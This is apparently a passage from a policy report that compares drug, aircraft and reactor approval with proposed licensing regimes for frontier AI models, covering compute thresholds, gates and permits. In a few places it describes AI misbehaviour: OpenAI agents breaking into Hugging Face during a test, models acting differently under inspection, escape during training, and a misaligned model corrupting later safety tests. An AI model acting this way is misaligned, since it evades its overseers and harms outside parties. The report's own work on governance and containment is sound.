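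Since 1992 drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's review. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million in fees, and in return the agency promises to meet performance goals. After a 60-day filing period, it aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The FDA develops these goals in consultation with the industry, patient advocates and others, and Congress renews the fee program every five years. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency also has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them leverage over it. According to preliminary FDA figures, the agency approved 76 percent of the priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024, and 68 percent of the standard ones, in the first round of review. Trials eliminate most of the failures before this stage, so the high approval rates don't prove that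 the FDA is lenient.

Approval often comes with a duty to carry out further studies, and companies are much slower to finish these. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such study commitments, or 31 percent, and had submitted another 8 for review. More recent figures are similar. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024, of which 30 percent were off schedule. Of the studies the FDA had imposed in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 percent, and 24 percent were late. The FDA had released companies from another 20 percent, for instance because a study was no longer feasible.

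These numbers somewhat overstate how much companies neglect the studies. The agency generally measures delay against the original schedule, even when it has accepted that a company needs more time, and about half of the off-schedule studies are trials in children, which can be hard to run. Still, companies have much less reason to finish trials once a drug is on sale than when they need the results to get it approved. An AI regulator that approves models on condition that developers complete important tests later should expect many of those tests to be late.

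The FDA normally has to give notice and hold a hearing before it withdraws a drug. The 1962 law makes an exception for an imminent hazard to public health, where the head of the department can suspend approval at once but cannot delegate the decision. Ordinary withdrawals can take years. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth because it raised levels of a hormone. A later trial found no meaningful benefit to babies, and the agency withdrew approval in 2023. The hormone level was a surrogate endpoint, something easier to measure than the outcome that matters. A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge is also a surrogate, and it can overstate or understate the danger.

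Even completed trials miss many safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new warning on the label. Doctors and patients can tolerate these late discoveries because most drug injuries happen one patient at a time, so the agency can act on early cases before many more occur. A regulator may not get early cases from an AI model that could cause a catastrophe.

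### Aircraft

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each plane. The production certificate confirms that the factory's quality system can reproduce the design accurately. The airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the design and is fit to fly, and it stays valid only while the owner maintains the plane properly.

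Most of the safety review happens during type certification. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules the design has to meet. If the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions intended to provide the same level of safety as those rules. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight test. FAA pilots also fly the plane. Toward the end, the plane must fly at least 150 hours to check its reliability, or 300 if its turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft.

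A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft design can amend its existing type certificate, and mainly has to re-examine what the change affects. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the design more or less from the beginning. Boeing's 737 family has flown since 1967 on amendments to one type certificate.

The best-known number in aviation safety applies to catastrophic failures, meaning those likely to kill most of the people on board. Each possible cause of such a failure should have a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. Regulators arrived at this figure from the accident record. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. New designs ought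 to do no worse. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Test flights cannot practically show that catastrophic failures will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual systems. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. This calculation is meaningless if a fire or a design error can disable both systems, so the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

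This method does not work for software, even in aircraft, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate and any error in it appears in every copy. So the FAA accepts evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the software. The usual industry standard, DO-178C, is strictest for the most critical software, where engineers trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. An AI developer could not do this for a trained model, because the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can say which of them fulfills which requirement.

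The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every calculation in a modern airliner, and federal law lets it delegate the work. Under a program the FAA set up in 2005, a manufacturer can form a unit of its own employees to determine, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of the design comply with the rules. The agency decides what to delegate, supervises the unit and issues the type certificate itself. The company's engineers know the plane best, but the company also pays their salaries, and this conflict of interest drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

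A completely new aircraft type takes roughly five to nine years to certify, though much of that overlaps with design work the manufacturer would do anyway. After certification, the manufacturer must report serious failures and defects. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify every plane of a type, and in an emergency it can ground them all immediately.

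### Reactors

A reactor becomes dangerous once it starts running, and it can't be moved somewhere safer if its safety case is wrong, so its owner needs permission before building it. An executive order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, so this report describes the procedure the agency used to license the reactors now in operation.

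Nearly all U.S. nuclear power reactors were licensed in two steps. The company first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held a public hearing. During construction, the company completed the design and applied for an operating license. This let work begin early, but it left the most important decision, whether the plant could operate, until the company had spent most of the money for the project. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, because state and local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning. Deciding this late also puts the regulator under great pressure to approve the license.

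Since 1989 a company has been able to apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a combined license to build and operate a nuclear plant. The company can use a standard design that the NRC has already certified and a site it has already reviewed. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass, with acceptance criteria for each, so the company and the NRC both know before construction what would count as a failure. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met all the criteria.

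The legal standard for reactors is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for public health and safety. Applicants meet it by showing that the plant would survive a set of specified accidents, such as a break in its largest coolant pipe, even if a safety component failed at the same time. This approach cannot show how likely an accident is, and it can miss combinations of failures that nobody specified.

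Probabilistic risk assessment addresses both problems. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as the loss of outside electricity. For each one, they follow what happens if each safety system works or fails, using failure rates from operating experience and estimates of human error, and they add up all the sequences that end in a damaged reactor core. To take an invented example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years. Its backup generators all fail to start in one case in 1,000, and one time in ten the operators cannot restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

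(1/30) × (1/1,000) × (1/10) = about 3 in a million per year

The NRC's benchmark for core damage, counting all accident sequences together, is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. About 95 reactors operate in the United States, so if each exactly met the benchmark, the country could expect roughly one core-damage accident a century. Developers of newer designs claim frequencies more than a hundred times lower. The benchmark guides the agency's decisions but is not the legal test for a license. It is a practical substitute for a broader goal, which is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident.

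The method took time to mature. The first large American study to use it appeared in 1975, and three years later an independent review concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. Regulators took the method more seriously after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because the accident resembled the sequences of small faults and operator errors that the study had found important.

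The company behind the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined license in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the reactors did not enter service until 2023 and 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and construction accounted for most of the delay and expense. Approval alone can also be expensive. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million preparing its first design for certification, which took about six years from application to final rule.

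The NRC also oversees a reactor for as long as it runs. It stations its own inspectors at the plants and can order changes, shut a reactor down or revoke its license, though it was slow to use these powers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

### The three procedures compared

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit approved | A drug for the uses on its label | A design, a factory and each plane | A plant at a particular site, sometimes with a certified standard design |
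| Who runs the tests | The company, through doctors and hospitals | The manufacturer, whose own staff also make many of the official findings; FAA pilots fly some tests | The applicant does the analysis; the NRC reviews it and inspects construction |
| Standard of proof | Tests showing safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Compliance with every rule; about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection; benchmark of 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
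| Typical time | Several years of trials, then about 8 to 12 months of review | About 5 to 9 years for a new type | About 4 years for the license at Vogtle, and more than a decade to build |
| Power after approval | Further studies, new warnings, withdrawal after a hearing, immediate suspension in an emergency | Binding repair orders; grounding | Resident inspectors, orders, shutdown, loss of license |

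None of these timetables suits frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a review took as long as the FDA's, the developer would often have a successor ready before it ended. Faster review would help only if there were good evidence to review. Drug companies, aircraft makers and reactor owners spend much longer producing evidence than the regulator spends reviewing it.

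### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Carpenter and Ezell derived their conditions for approval regulation from the drug industry and mention reactors only in passing. Applying the same conditions to all three industries and to AI gives this result:

| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Yes | Yes, with rules for modified designs | Yes | Weakly |
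| Identifiable firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the leading developers, less so for companies that build on their models |
| Measurable hazards | Mostly | Mostly, except in software | Partly, through calculation | Partly for known kinds of misuse; no for misalignment and unforeseen dangers |
| Observable tests | Mostly | Yes, though often through the manufacturer's staff | Yes | Only if the law creates access |
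| Observable development | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the use of computing power |
| Enforceability | Strong before sale, weaker afterwards | Strong | Strong | Moderate for models that developers run themselves; weak for open weights and foreign models |

Evidence from thousands of patients adds up because they all take the same molecule, but an AI model can change from week to week. Developers and customers can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product and whether old test results still apply to it. The FAA's rules for amended certificates offer a partial answer. However, an aircraft engineer can usually tell which systems a new engine will affect, while a little extra training may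 change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training data. An AI regulator would therefore often have to repeat a broad set of tests after a small change.

The firms are easier to identify, because frontier models are so expensive to train that few companies can do it. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few firms. Large regulated firms also have compliance departments that keep records and deal with the agency, which makes them easier to oversee. This advantage may not last, because more efficient training or cheap ways to improve existing models could bring in smaller developers with fewer resources for compliance. A company may also offer the public a model that another company trained, and decide on important safeguards without access to the information it would need to test them.

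Measuring the hazards is the most serious difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance: Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible harms but can't put probabilities on them, and deep ambiguity, in which they can't even complete the list. Drug regulators face less of both than AI regulators would. Tests of AI tend to cover only what the testers have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

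The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, whose worst accidents are too rare to measure their frequency directly. Its analysts can estimate the risk because a reactor consists of pumps, valves and generators with known failure rates, connected in known ways. A neural network has no comparable parts, and a misaligned model, unlike a pump, might behave differently during an inspection. A developer could estimate the probability that its model will cause a catastrophe, but at present the estimate would be mostly judgment, and a regulator should not treat it like a measured failure rate.

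Known kinds of misuse are easier to test for. Testers can measure whether a model finds security flaws in software, or whether people who use it do better at a laboratory task than people who don't. These tests have flaws, but people can repeat them and dispute the results.

Drug trials are hard to hide because they need hospitals, doctors, patients and a filing with the FDA. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing, and could run an evaluation ten times and submit the most reassuring result. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers document their models inconsistently and may not write up some internal tests. They contrast this with banking, where regulators follow hundreds or thousands of indicators for each firm every quarter and government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. But the openness of drug testing comes partly from regulation.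 A law could create much of the same openness in AI testing by requiring developers to register planned evaluations, keep complete logs and admit inspectors.

AI development is already visible to some extent. Nobody can build a reactor in secret, and training a frontier model from scratch takes a large data center, so companies that rent out computing power may notice it even if the developer doesn't disclose it. Later modifications need much less computing power and are harder to see. Unlike a failed drug left on the shelf, an unreleased model could also cause harm, because someone could steal it and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centers, much as a reactor owner needs permission before construction.

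The FDA gets a great deal of help enforcing drug law from doctors, who decide whether to prescribe a drug, and insurers, who decide whether to pay for it. An illegal product therefore has trouble reaching most patients. No similar professions stand between a frontier model and its users. A regulator can still fine a developer or stop it from running a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, and models from abroad may arrive without having passed its tests. Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules much more important for AI than for drugs. They see some hope in the history of European drug regulation, which was once looser than American regulation but became stricter over time instead of dragging American standards down.

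A law can help create some of these conditions, such as observable tests and development, which make it hard for a developer to hide what it knows. They mostly help when a developer knows about a risk and accepts it. Measurable hazards matter most when the danger goes undetected, and that condition is the furthest from being met. A government could therefore build a respectable inspection regime within a few years and still miss dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

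This does not mean a government must wait until AI meets every condition. Drug regulation didn't meet them at the start either. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it didn't require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Testing methods improved alongside the law. The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency existed to make companies find out.

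The problem with following the same path is that disasters prompted much of the progress. American legislators learned from thalidomide, which mostly harmed families in other countries, and the terrible damage stopped when doctors stopped prescribing the drug. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the gradual approach has this weakness, because the most severe AI risks might cause harm that is hard to recover from.

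### What carries over from each

The most useful part of drug regulation is the rule that the agency must refuse approval when the evidence is inadequate, even if it has found no danger. Without this rule, an AI regulator with the power to block a model would have to prove that the model is dangerous, often with less information than the developer. Drug law also requires evidence of benefit. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has neglected this requirement, and that nobody can weigh benefits against harms while developers merely assert the benefits. Providing such evidence would be difficult for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and no label listing the approved ones. The institute thinks FDA-style review fits particular applications better than the underlying models, for which financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide.

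Gradual exposure, as in Phases I to III of drug trials, carries over only partly to AI models. Releasing a model to a few hundred customers and then to more will reveal ordinary faults and common kinds of misuse. It protects poorly against a danger that needs only one user, or against a model that behaves well until it has wider access. The early stages would also need security against theft and escape, which drug trials do not need.

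The designer of an AI licensing regime should copy how aviation regulators handle novelty and change. Special conditions let the FAA deal with a feature that its rules do not cover, without waiting for new legislation or approving the design unexamined. Amended certificates let it concentrate on what is different. Both would be valuable for AI, where developers release a new version every few weeks, provided the regulator assumes that a change may have wide effects until tests show otherwise. The one-in-a-billion target is the least transferable part, because it depends on an accident record, known components and independent backups. Two safeguards around a model are not independent if the same trick defeats both. An AI regulator will probably also delegate work to the developer's staff, whether or not anyone recommends it, because it too will be short of experts.

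Reactor licensing is the best precedent for controlling an activity that is dangerous even before a product reaches customers. Its combined license also suggests a way to avoid leaving the decision until it is too late to refuse. Before training, the regulator and the developer could agree which tests the finished model must pass, what scores would count as failure and what the developer must then do. Inspectors based at the company could check that it ran the tests as agreed. They could also see models that it uses internally but never submits for release. Reactor risk assessment is worth copying too, even long before analysts have reliable numbers. They could trace how a stolen model or a failed safeguard could lead step by step to a catastrophe, and what might stop it at each step.

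## Choosing who needs a license, for what and at which stage

How many dangerous models escape licensing depends on which models and activities the law covers, who has to apply, and when. A law that covers only the public release of very large models would miss a small model with dangerous capabilities, as well as a large one that its developer keeps in-house.

### Model, developer, activity or data center

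A regulator that approves models one at a time has to define what counts as one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think regulation should not start with individual models. A commercial AI system may combine several models with software that lets them use tools and divide up work, and its abilities depend on how these parts work together. They imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass review on its own, but the two could still be dangerous together.

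Other risks come from a developer's conduct rather than its models' properties. A developer might fail to secure an algorithm that would let a foreign government train its own powerful models. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish its internal procedure for detecting saboteurs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply mainly to large developers, much as American banking and insurance law applies to firms. They think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's financial product than a pill, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to watch for attacks on it. A company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

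Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A covered firm might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. A House bill, summarized in Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would also apply its continuing assessments to "very large frontier developers".

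This approach works better for disclosure than for a veto. Disclosing one decision too many wastes a little of a firm's time, but a firm that wrongly thinks a decision is too minor to need approval breaks the law. Developers would reasonably want to know in advance which acts need approval, so an approval regime still needs a list of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose licensing. They leave open what large developers should have to do, and mention possibilities ranging from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

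A developer might try to avoid a rule based on spending by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators are familiar with this tactic, and banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control. It would also be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. The more serious objection is that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous too, and then a rule for the biggest spenders would leave most of the danger unaddressed. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and admit that they don't have a very good answer, though they argue that the leading firms would still need special rules.

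A law can also require a license for an activity, regardless of who carries it out, or for the place where it happens. Some of the proposals that Carpenter and Ezell list would license large data centers, an appealing approach because data centers are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the main reasons for monitoring computing hardware: frontier training requires enormous amounts of it, and outsiders can detect it at that scale.

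President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the owners of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and capacity. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold for a frontier model, in just under 12 days. In practice it would take longer, because clusters never run at their theoretical maximum.

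The owner of a data center may not know what a customer is training, and the customer could split the training between data centers. *Certified Safe* recommends "know your customer" rules, which banks already follow to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would have to verify who is buying large amounts of computing power, and the buyer would need a license. These rules would help the regulator find unlicensed training, but they wouldn't show whether the resulting model is safe.

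The most workable arrangement is probably to license the developer and require separate approval for a few named steps. Data-center rules would then let the regulator check what the developer tells it.

### Where to set the threshold

Most proposals define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. *Certified Safe* takes its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the Biden order, and California uses the same number. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

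A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can follow a company's progress by tracking the resources it uses. They can also roughly predict the next model's abilities from "scaling laws", which relate performance to the resources used in training. But this works only while developers improve their models mainly through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Caputo saw increasing evidence that developers' reliance on pretraining was ending.

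OpenAI's o1-mini is an example of a model that a compute threshold misses. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, a California bill that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and that the governor vetoed that month.

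A rough calculation supports them. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A Microsoft research paper suggested that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, though the number may be wrong. Suppose OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model at the time. The total is

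6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of the threshold. Even if we also assume that later training took up a fifth of all the compute, the top of the range industry observers were suggesting, the total rises to only 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model would still have fallen below the threshold under California's broader way of counting. No threshold for training compute includes the compute a model uses to produce an answer, although models of this kind do better on many tasks when they use more of it. A few months later OpenAI released another small model, o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

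Neither small model caused a catastrophe. The largest models have since grown, so a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations may still cover the most capable model of the day, but it is much less likely to cover a smaller model that can do nearly the same things.

Developers can also arrange their work to stay under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that a rule limited to the final, successful training run would let them leave out much of the compute used in development. For example, a developer could spend 8 × 10²⁵ operations training a large model that it never releases, then use that model to teach a smaller one, whose own training takes 3 × 10²⁵. Each figure is below the threshold, but the paper's approach would count both toward the smaller model's total, which would exceed the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

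Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases that are harder to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a statute has to say whether the repeated work counts. A model that keeps learning after deployment might never legally finish its training. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. The drafters would have to decide whether the design's origin makes the second model covered, and whether it matters that human researchers did part of the work.

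A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. An amendment to SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by also requiring a training cost of at least $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can change the European Union's threshold itself, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The center wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities.

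A capability threshold targets the danger itself, but it gives developers a stronger incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one brings their model under the law. The obvious remedy is to make the tests compulsory for models below the threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from a Washington research and advocacy group, would require this. According to *RTFB*, Zvi's commentary on the bill, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁴ operations would have to test it every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to report the result and stop training.

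Spending is easier for legislators to follow than computing power, and the list of companies that spend the most changes more slowly than the list of best models. Drafters have to specify which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion includes all research and development on advanced AI. The later bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, a much higher threshold because training is only part of the cost of research. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one of the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, so a developer could have trained several of them without reaching the later bill's limit.

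Requiring a developer to meet every test, rather than any one of them, narrows the law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises companies to check both their models and their revenue against California's definitions. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both. This spares start-ups those duties, but it also means that a company with little revenue faces lighter rules even if its model is dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) discusses other elements a definition could include, such as the context in which a developer deploys the model.

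A licensing system meant to prevent catastrophes should apply when any one of its criteria is met. Spending above a set amount could trigger the developer license, and either high training compute or a worrying test result could trigger approval for the model. The regulator also needs some discretion near the compute threshold. *Certified Safe* would let it cover a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design.

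### Why a gate at public release comes too late

Each possible gate prevents different harms, and the regulator knows less at the early ones.

| Gate | Harm that a refusal can still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft of the finished model; escape during training or tests | The regulator has only forecasts to go on |
| Before internal use | Damage to the developer's own research and security; harm by agents working inside the company | Outsiders can hardly tell use from testing |
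| Before limited release | Misuse by the first customers | The model already exists and may already be in use internally |
| Before public release | Misuse by anyone with an account | The same, and the developer has more money at stake |
| Before publishing weights | Copies that nobody can recall and anyone can modify | No correction afterwards |
| After modification | New dangers from further training or new tools | The law has to define a significant change |

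The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so an approval requirement at limited or public release would have come too late to stop them. Developers would run more tests under an approval regime, because giving a regulator good evidence about a model's hacking ability means repeatedly running a model that may be able to hack while trying to elicit its most harmful behavior. The regulator therefore has to set conditions for the tests too, such as what the test computers may connect to and who must monitor them, or the approval requirement could increase the number of dangerous experiments.

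Both detailed proposals could include such conditions. *Certified Safe* proposes that safety measures for early testing be approved before training begins, and that risky experiments be confined to a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, applicants for a training permit would be judged partly on how they would keep the model from escaping during training. A developer might argue that a test on a finished model is no longer training, so a statute should explicitly cover testing. Even then, a regulator might approve a containment plan that looks adequate but fails.

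Internal use raises a different problem, because it can go on for months and affect later models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a misaligned model whose developer uses it to build new models, update old ones or monitor the company's computer security. A fault in that model could spread to everything it works on. If the misalignment went undetected, the model might help write a later model's training code and run its safety tests before that later model reached the regulator. The application would then be less reliable, because the regulator would be deciding whether to veto the release using evidence that the misaligned model had helped produce.

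They also give the example of a developer that has no customers for its powerful model but uses it to make money on the financial markets, where its trades affect other people. California's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text at Counsel Stack, allows for such cases because it includes a developer's development, storage and use of a frontier model as well as its deployment.

However, a gate before internal use is hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* rates secret training as a "shallow" problem, meaning that good solutions are available, because the computing power and expense are hard to hide. But it rates unapproved deployment, including secret internal use, as "deep", meaning that approval regulation may fail without much more work on the problem. From outside the company, a model doing a real programming job looks the same as one taking a programming test. The developer's staff also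 need to use a new model to some extent to learn what it can do.

Legislators could make internal use easier to distinguish from testing by defining it by the access a developer gives its model. A developer might be free to test a model in isolation, but need approval before letting it change the company's code, handle the weights of other models or act on the internet without a person confirming each step. Inspectors can check access permissions in a company's records more easily than they can check what its staff intended. There would still be disputes over borderline cases, and a developer could hide its internal use by keeping false records.

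### How "Certified Safe" divides the decision

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for new aircraft types into a scheme with five phases, each ending at a gate. The report invents a Federal AI Administration to run the scheme.

In the Ideation phase, the developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much compute it expects to use for training. The phase is mostly a filter, since most projects fall below 10²⁶ operations and go no further in the process.

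In the Before Training phase, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials decides on the application, which has to include:

- the model's design, training data and planned use;
- a timeline of the training, with the exact number of operations;
- forecasts of how capable the model will be at various checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), with a margin of error for each;
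- safety measures for the training, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- the data centers involved, with evidence that their security suits the model's expected capabilities.

The forecasts matter most, because the board uses them to set the required level of safety and security. A developer that forecasts too high pays for protection it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low risks having its training interrupted. For instance, the board could halt training if the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further.

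During the Training phase, the agency conducts inspections and compares the results at each checkpoint with the forecasts. The agency and the developer also prepare for the final decision. The agency takes the lead on a Certification Basis, which lists every requirement the finished model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. At the FAA, planning is a separate stage before any testing, so planning during training should shorten the delay.

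Once training has finished, the developer carries out the experiments. The agency, which has full access to the model, checks them by repeating a sample, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can either alter it and redo much of the testing, or apply for a narrower use to which the requirement doesn't apply. If the model meets the requirements, the agency issues a model deployment card stating where and how the developer may use it. Any other use is illegal. A developer that wanted a model only for trusted staff could get a card for that purpose, and might face fewer requirements, for example on bias.

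The Post-Deployment phase consists of inspections, incident reports and repeated tests. The developer must tell the agency when it plans to fine-tune a model to fix a safety problem, but it can usually keep the model in service while some tests are repeated. This is sensible for urgent repairs but rather lenient for other changes, since a small amount of extra training can have wide effects.

The scheme's timetable is out of date. When the report appeared in 2024, developers released a new generation of models every one or two years, which left time for all five phases. OpenAI now releases versions weeks apart. An agency would have to treat most of them as modifications of an approved model, and the rules for modifications are the least developed part of the scheme. The forecasts have probably become less reliable too, because scaling laws were developed for pretraining and more of the improvement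 in models now comes from other methods.

*Certified Safe* suggests that the law might at first require approval only before a model goes on the market, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument against waiting, since the harm came before release and no thief was involved.

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. Those below 10²⁴ operations start out with no restrictions. At the next level, developers register their plans and run the monthly tests. High-concern systems are those that have a capability that could pose a major security risk, or that are at or very near the frontier. They need up to four permits, covering the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Systems at the highest level face further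 countermeasures.

| | *Certified Safe* | Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where control begins | Planned training above 10²⁶ operations | Registration and tests from 10²⁴; permits for high-concern systems |
| Data centers | Certified as part of the training application, or in advance up to a given security level | Permit for a particular collection of hardware |
| Training | One authorization, with forecasts for each checkpoint | Permit for a particular system with stated features |
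| Holding the weights | Security conditions in the training authorization | Separate permit for each set of weights |
| Deployment | Card listing the permitted uses | Permit for a final version and a specific set of users |
| Later changes | Notice to the agency and some new tests | New application after a substantial change |

The permit for weights is the most useful difference. It applies to anyone who holds a dangerous model, including a firm that bought a copy of the weights, while *Certified Safe* concentrates on the company that trains the model.

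The drawback is a large number of applications. A developer that added a feature would have to apply again if the original training permit didn't mention it, and Zvi finds it unclear what counts as a feature. The bill offers a form of less than two pages for specialized systems such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Zvi agrees that ordinary projects need an easy process, but thinks the decision should depend mostly on what the underlying model can do rather than on its stated purpose. Otherwise, someone could describe a general-purpose model as a search engine to avoid review.

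Zvi also worries that a developer could assemble expensive training resources, or even finish a model, without being able to predict whether it will get the next permit. Each additional approval stage gives the regulator another chance to find a danger but adds risk for investors. Agreeing on the requirements in advance, as *Certified Safe* proposes, reduces that uncertainty somewhat. The 2024 bill exempts existing systems, so a developer would have reason to finish a model just before the law took effect.

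The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) is narrower than the center's earlier version. Besides including the $1 billion exemption, it would require an independent auditor to confirm that a developer's safeguards are adequate. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a deployment permit. The proposal also lists hardware monitoring and emergency powers among its main policies, and it would require data centers to meet security standards. Those standards protect against theft, but a deployment permit does less to control what a developer does with its model before deployment.

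### What gets past a national gate

If a regulator refuses to approve a model, a criminal or foreign intelligence service that steals the weights can still use it. The usual remedy is to make security a condition of training. *Certified Safe* proposes grading data centers by the attackers they can resist, from those capable of moderate effort up to state-level cyber institutions, and matching the grade to the model's expected capabilities. The rules would also cover staff credentials and the code that interacts with the model.

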